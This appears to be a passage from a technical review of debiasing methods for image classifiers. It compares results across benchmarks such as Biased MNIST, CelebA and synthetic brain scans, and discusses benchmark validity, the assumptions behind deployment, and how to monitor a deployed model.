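Even a carefully tuned and fully reported result comes from one dataset. A hospital or shop considering a debiasing method needs to know whether the method would help on its own images. In comparisons between datasets, methods that do well on one often do badly on another, which is a reason for caution.

### The same methods on three datasets

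Shrestha and colleagues ran their seven methods on CelebA's hair-colour task, Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. The table gives unbiased accuracy. For explicit methods, the last two columns are averages over different choices of bias labels.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST, version 1 | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
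| RUBi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRMv1 | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group DRO scores 8.2 points higher than the standard model on CelebA, but 14.8 points lower on Biased MNIST and 18.4 points lower on GQA-OOD. Learning from Failure ranks last on CelebA and first on Biased MNIST.

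A rank correlation is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two datasets and −1 if the order is reversed. Calculated from the table, it is −0.48 between CelebA and Biased MNIST, −0.07 between CelebA and GQA-OOD, and 0.67 between Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. With only eight entries, even 0.67 could be due to chance. That figure also depends on the averaging, and drops to about −0.08 if the explicit methods on GQA-OOD use only the head and tail labels.

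Differences between the networks, as well as between the datasets, may explain the changes in rank. Shrestha and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CelebA, a small four-layer network on Biased MNIST and BUTD on GQA-OOD, so the network changed whenever the dataset did.

Learning from Failure isn't always the best method when there are several biases. In UrbanCars, a set of artificially composed images, both the background and a nearby object predict whether a car is an urban or a country model. Sarridis and colleagues report that Learning from Failure is 97.2% accurate on images with the training correlations, but 63.2 points less accurate when both biases conflict with the class. Group DRO is 91.6% accurate on the former and only 16.4 points less accurate on the latter. With two classes and two yes/no biases, UrbanCars has just eight groups, fewer than Biased MNIST.

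### Do benchmarks agree with each other?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods across several datasets. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on Waterbirds and NICO++, so the disagreement isn't explained by one of them having become too easy to separate the methods.

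Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. A standard model should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they train one standard model and one that gives small groups more weight. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels $Y_w$ of the worst group's test images $X_w$:

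$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{standard}})} .$$

A high $K$ means that the bias causes much of the loss in performance and that reweighting recovers some of it. CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32, a version of Colored MNIST 0.80 and NICO++ −0.47. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the bias in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they made the bias in Waterbirds harder to use by adding noise to the backgrounds.

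Three of the eleven benchmarks they examined failed the third requirement. One of these, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements because a standard model did almost equally well on every group.

$K$ measures the harm of a bias by how much reweighting helps, so it can understate the harm when reweighting works poorly. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness, but it matters for Biased MNIST. On version 1, upweighting with one labelled variable did worse on average than the standard model, so $K$ could be low there even though accuracy falls as the biases get stronger.

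Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for their own data, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best on it. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new, and the recommended method was best or tied for best on five. But according to the published scores, the rule's mean worst-group accuracy is 71.8%, only slightly above the 71.5% from always using Group DRO. Always using ReSample, the method with the best average on the benchmarks that passed, gives 72.3%. The rule did worse than ReSample because of one bad recommendation, which lost 7.7 points on the MetaShift dataset.

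Bell and colleagues also found that Group DRO, reweighting and resampling were among the most reliable methods across benchmarks. This seems to contradict the results on Biased MNIST, where upweighting and Group DRO had the lowest averages. But their benchmarks had well-defined group labels, so the comparison can't show how well these methods work on biases that nobody has labelled.

One of the eight datasets was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region. All three selection rules led to a worst-group accuracy of about 59%. Dollar Street's $K$ was low, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for removing misleading correlations are the right way to improve accuracy in poorly served regions. They also object to using CelebA as a benchmark at all, because its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators.

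The problem appears to persist in more recent work. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework with 12 methods and 7 datasets, cites inconsistent datasets and metrics as an obstacle to comparing methods. The results in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) show how much one method's gain can vary across datasets. Just Train Twice (JTT), an implicit method, uses a briefly trained network to find difficult examples, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. It raised worst-group accuracy by 33.9 points on CelebA and 14.1 on Waterbirds, but only 4.5 on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

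### Gains on digits and gains on photographs

Shrestha and colleagues built version 2 of Biased MNIST to test OccamNets, which change the network architecture instead of the loss. An OccamNet has exits at several depths, each of which makes its own prediction. At each exit, a gate determines whether the image stops there or continues to deeper layers. Training focuses the later exits on images that the earlier ones classify poorly.

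An OccamNet also restricts which parts of the image it uses. Each exit scores every location for every class. If a location's score for the correct class is below average, training pushes that location's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that it has little influence on the answer.

BAdd, the explicit method of Sarridis and colleagues, does almost the opposite of most debiasing methods. During training, it adds features that encode the bias variables to the network's own features before the final layer. Aligned images then have a low loss even if the network has learned nothing about the bias, so it can learn the signal instead. Afterwards, BAdd removes the added features and retrains only the final layer.

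The table compares each method with a standard network. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method and test | Standard | With method | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccamNet, Biased MNIST version 2 | 36.8% | 65.0% | 28.2 points | 45% |
| OccamNet, COCO-on-Places | 35.6% | 43.4% | 7.8 points | 12% |
| OccamNet, action recognition | 51.3% | 52.6% | 1.3 points | 3% |
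| BAdd, FB-Biased-MNIST at 0.99 | 25.5% | 69.5% | 44.0 points | 59% |
| BAdd, CelebA, all groups | 93.0% | 95.3% | 2.3 points | 33% |
| BAdd, CelebA, conflicting images | 86.7% | 92.7% | 6.0 points | 45% |

COCO-on-Places shows real objects on new backgrounds, with buses mostly in front of balloons and birds in front of trees. BAR, an action recognition dataset, contains ordinary photographs in which each action has a typical background. OccamNet's gain on BAR is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

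OccamNet's gains are smaller on photographs, whether measured in points or as a share of the errors. The results for individual variables suggest one reason. On Biased MNIST, OccamNet eliminated the majority/minority difference for the distracting letters, which was 11.0 points for a ResNet-18, but left differences of 34.8 points for digit colour and 32.9 for digit size. Ignoring parts of the image helps when the misleading feature is in another cell of the grid, but not when it belongs to the digit. A photograph of a climber on a rock has no such grid, and recognising the action may require part of the rock.

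BAdd's results shrink much less on CelebA than the gains in percentage points suggest. The gain on conflicting images is small because the standard model was already right on 86.7% of them, but BAdd still removed 45% of the errors. Sarridis and colleagues highlight improvements of 27.5 points on FB-Biased-MNIST and 5.5 on CelebA. Both are measured against the second-best method, and the CelebA figure covers only conflicting images. Over all groups, the lead is 2.1 points. The CelebA task also differs from the one in the earlier comparison, because here the network predicts gender and heavy make-up is the bias variable.

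OccamNets don't need bias labels, but BAdd needs either the labels or a separate model that can predict them. A deployer with neither couldn't use BAdd directly, even if its test results carried over well to the deployed system.

### Controlled bias in synthetic brain scans

A generator can also produce images that look more like those a real system would receive. For *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in medical imaging AI*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) created 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. They modelled the deformations on differences between 50 real scans. One deformation represented a disease, and another, in a different region, was the bias variable. The bias deformation appeared in 70% of the scans with the disease and 30% of those without.

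Each artificial subject had three versions: one without the bias deformation, one with it near the disease region and one with it far away. Stanley and colleagues could therefore train the same network on the same subjects and attribute any extra difference to the bias. The table gives the gap in true positive rate (the share of diseased scans that the network detected) between subjects with and without the bias deformation, after subtracting the gap found in the version without bias.

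| Method | Bias near the disease | Bias far away |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.1 points | 17.4 points |
| Reweighting | 0.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Unlearning | 12.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Separate models for the two groups | −2.3 points | −3.1 points |

Reweighting, which resembles group upweighting, almost eliminated the gap, but the task was easier than Biased MNIST. There was only one bias variable, with two values, so there were only four groups, and the smallest had 140 training images. The bias was also weaker. Seeing the deformation multiplied the odds of disease by 2.3, whereas a single match in version 1 of Biased MNIST multiplies the odds of a digit by 21.

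Unlearning is meant to remove information about the bias from the network's internal features. After unlearning, a classifier could predict the bias label from those features no better than chance, but much of the gap remained when the bias was near the disease. When Stanley and colleagues applied unlearning to the scans without bias deformation, average accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.3%. As with digit position in Biased MNIST, treating a harmless variable as a bias can make a model worse.

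The version without bias also revealed a fault in the separate models. Their gap looks close to zero in the table only because it was already 22.9 points without any bias deformation. Each model had learned from unequal numbers of diseased and healthy scans. Real scans would have had no unbiased version for comparison.

Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that real scans contain many interacting biases, some imperceptible to people. They tested only one bias at a time on one network, and propose adding more biases to find out why reweighting fails on some real datasets. The results on Biased MNIST suggest that having too few images in each group may be part of the reason.

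### What the step from test to use assumes

To conclude from a good test result that a method will be robust in use, a deployer has to assume that:

- the biases that matter in use are among those in the test
- they have a few distinct values and vary independently within each class
- the signal is always clear enough to give the answer
- the training data contain examples that conflict with each bias
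- the score weights errors in the same way as their consequences
- relying on what is usually true is always a fault

Real biases often differ from the ones in a generated test. Bell and colleagues note, for example, that chest X-ray classifiers can learn features of the scanner and then fail at a new hospital. A new scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data. Biased MNIST doesn't test how a model handles such unfamiliar features, because every colour in its test set also occurs in training.

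COCO-on-Places tests both kinds of change. PGI, an explicit method, pushes a network to make similar predictions for easy and difficult groups of the same class. With a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy from 35.6% to 42.7% on familiar backgrounds in new pairings. This gain didn't carry over to backgrounds that never appeared in training, where accuracy was 52.8% with PGI and 53.2% without it.

The biases in real data may also affect fewer examples. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the magnitude of a feature's bias as how much the distribution of classes among examples with that feature differs from the distribution overall. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that have any feature above a chosen magnitude. With a low threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset on predicting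 reoffending. In existing benchmarks it was 1.

In version 1 of Biased MNIST, every value of every variable has a magnitude of about 0.79 by this measure, so its prevalence is also 1. Each digit colour is evidence for a particular digit, such as green for 1 and red for 2, so no image is neutral. Most real photographs lack any given misleading object. Suppose that half the people in a collection are men, 5% of the photographs include a skateboard, and all the skateboarders are men. A skateboard identifies a man with certainty, but 47% of the photographs without one still show men, so its absence is only weak evidence against a man. Kuang and colleagues found that existing implicit methods depend on high prevalence and fail when it is low.

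Real biases also do not vary independently. *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) examined three CelebA labels linked to age: female, attractive and wearing lipstick. Of the faces labelled young, 43.75% had all three labels and 58.28% had at least two. If the labels were independent among young faces and 43.75% had all three, at least 85% would have two or more. The labels therefore occur together far more often than they would if they were independent. Such clustering changes how much a network can gain by combining biases, as the calculations for Biased MNIST showed.

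Many bias variables, such as lighting or scanner age, also vary gradually. Stanley and colleagues came closer to gradual variation by changing the strength of the bias deformation from subject to subject, but they still gave the methods they tested only a yes/no label. A tester who divides a gradual variable into two groups can miss a failure at one end of the range.

Training data may contain no conflicting examples. In BAR, the training photographs show climbing on rocks, while the test photographs show it on snowy slopes. The dataset has no bias labels, so Shrestha and colleagues trained a network for one pass and treated the 20% of images with the highest loss as the difficult group. With these labels, Group DRO's accuracy was 38.7%, well below the standard model's 51.3%, while PGI reached 53.6%. A high loss may just mean that a photograph is confusing, and giving such photographs more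 weight can't supply the missing combination of action and background.

Equal group weights involve a judgement about costs. If $q_g$ is the share of cases in group $g$, $c_g$ is the cost of an error there and $a_g$ is the accuracy, the expected cost per case is

$$\sum_g q_g\, c_g\, (1 - a_g) .$$

Choosing a model by its mean per-group accuracy gives the same result as minimising this cost if $q_g c_g$ is equal for all groups. In CelebA's training data, non-blond women outnumber blond men by about 52 to 1, so weighting the groups equally makes an error on a blond man count about 52 times as much as an error on a non-blond woman. That ratio is hard to justify for hair colour, but giving errors on a rare group much more weight could be reasonable if the error were a missed disease.

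### When the usual answer is the best guess

A network does best on Biased MNIST by ignoring everything except the digit's shape. This is reasonable because the shape is nearly always legible, as the 98% accuracy with weaker biases showed. But a deployed system will sometimes receive an image too dark or blurred to identify. If a photograph shows a rose but nothing of its colour, and 60% of roses are red, answering "red" is right 60% of the time, while choosing among four colours at random is right only 25%.

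Relying on such frequencies is a fault when they don't hold where the system is used, or when the system follows them against clear evidence in the image. The perfect-vision model's results suggest that a network can learn to recognise rare cases without forgetting which cases are common.

If only the frequencies differ between training and use, and red roses look the same in both places, a deployer can adjust a model's probabilities without retraining it. By Bayes' rule,

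$$P_{\text{use}}(a \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(a \mid x)\, \frac{P_{\text{use}}(a)}{P_{\text{train}}(a)} ,$$

where $x$ is the image and $a$ is a possible answer. Take the detector that reports the right colour 70% of the time. When it reports blue, a model with the training frequencies gives red a probability of 46% and blue 27%. At a florist that sells equal numbers of all four colours, the adjusted probability of blue is 70%. The correction requires accurate probabilities from the model and a good estimate of the frequencies in use, but it keeps the advantage of knowing which answers are likely.

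Results on COCO-on-Places show that a method can lose accuracy by suppressing useful context. On photographs with the usual backgrounds, PGI with a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 77.5%. It would raise overall accuracy only if at least 51% of the photographs in use had familiar backgrounds in new pairings, assuming that the rest had the usual ones. For OccamNet, which lost only 0.9 points on the usual backgrounds and gained 7.8 on the new pairings, that threshold is about 10%. On these results, a deployer who expects mostly ordinary photographs has good reason to prefer OccamNet to PGI, even though their accuracies on the new pairings are almost the same.

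### Does failure tell more than success?

On Biased MNIST, a method can receive labels for every bias, the digits are legible and the test shift is known. Failure under these conditions suggests, but does not prove, that a method will also fail in use, where the labels are incomplete and the images are harder. If that inference holds, Group DRO's score of 16.6% with all seven labels is stronger evidence against it than a high score would be in its favour.

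But Biased MNIST is harder than real use in other respects. Its seven strong biases affect every image, and grouping the images by all seven leaves most groups empty. A method could fail under these conditions and still work well on data with one bias and four large groups, as Group DRO does on CelebA.

The size of the network is a less likely explanation. In version 2, Shrestha and colleagues used a ResNet-18, the same type of network as on CelebA, and labelled all six variables. Group DRO scored 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the standard model. PGI scored 48.6% with the same network and access to group labels, so at least one explicit method could use the information in the labels despite the many small groups. This result and Group DRO's much better result on the eight groups of UrbanCars suggest that Group DRO handles sparse groups poorly, rather than that it is generally unable to deal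 with more than one bias.

Group DRO's failure is a good reason not to give it a long list of attributes that divides the data into thousands of nearly empty groups, but it is little reason to reject the method for one well-understood bias with hundreds of examples in each group. Successes are also specific to the conditions tested. Learning from Failure's lead on version 1 shows that an implicit method can reduce several biases at once, but its collapse on UrbanCars shows that a deployer can't count on this elsewhere.

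### What a deployer must add

The most direct evidence is a labelled sample from where the system will be used. A deployer should run both the standard and the debiased model on it and compare their errors by group. If accuracy on a group is around 80%, estimating it with a margin of error of ±5 points requires about 246 examples. If the group makes up 0.85% of cases, like the blond men in CelebA's training data, getting that many from a random sample would take about 29,000 cases. It is usually cheaper to search for members of rare groups and label more of them, then use a smaller random sample to estimate how common each group is.

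Someone also has to look for biases that nobody listed in advance. Sarridis and colleagues compared a standard gender classifier's accuracy across CelebA's other attributes. Accuracy on the under-represented groups was 98.5% for smiling but 86.7% for heavy make-up, so they chose make-up as one of the biases to address. This check works only for attributes that have labels.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for unknown shortcuts, tests whether they cause the predictions, and builds balanced training groups without human annotation. It forms groups for one shortcut at a time, so three classes and ten yes/no shortcuts give 60 groups, rather than the 3,072 that combining all the shortcuts would give. This avoids most of the empty groups that were a problem for explicit methods on Biased MNIST, but balancing each shortcut separately doesn't ensure that their combinations are balanced.

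For other kinds of data, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several representations of the same examples, since a bias that is hard to see in one may be clearer in another. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks, including medical images. That is encouraging, but a benchmark can confirm a discovered bias only if it already has group labels for that bias. A deployer would have to check any newly suspected bias on field data, preferably by changing only the suspected feature of the input.

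Monitoring has to continue after launch because correlations can change without any visible change in the inputs. Suppose a classifier identifies digits by colour alone, and the share of aligned images falls from 70% to 10%. Its accuracy also falls from 70% to 10%, but each colour, digit and predicted label still occurs 10% of the time, so a dashboard that tracks only these frequencies would show no change.

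The deployer therefore needs to regularly check a random sample of cases against the correct answers, including cases where the model was confident. If accuracy is normally 90%, checking about 315 cases gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. A fall within a group that makes up only 1% of cases would barely change overall accuracy, so rare groups need their own samples. Even if 3,000 random cases contain no example of a suspected combination, it could still occur in up to about one case in 1,000.
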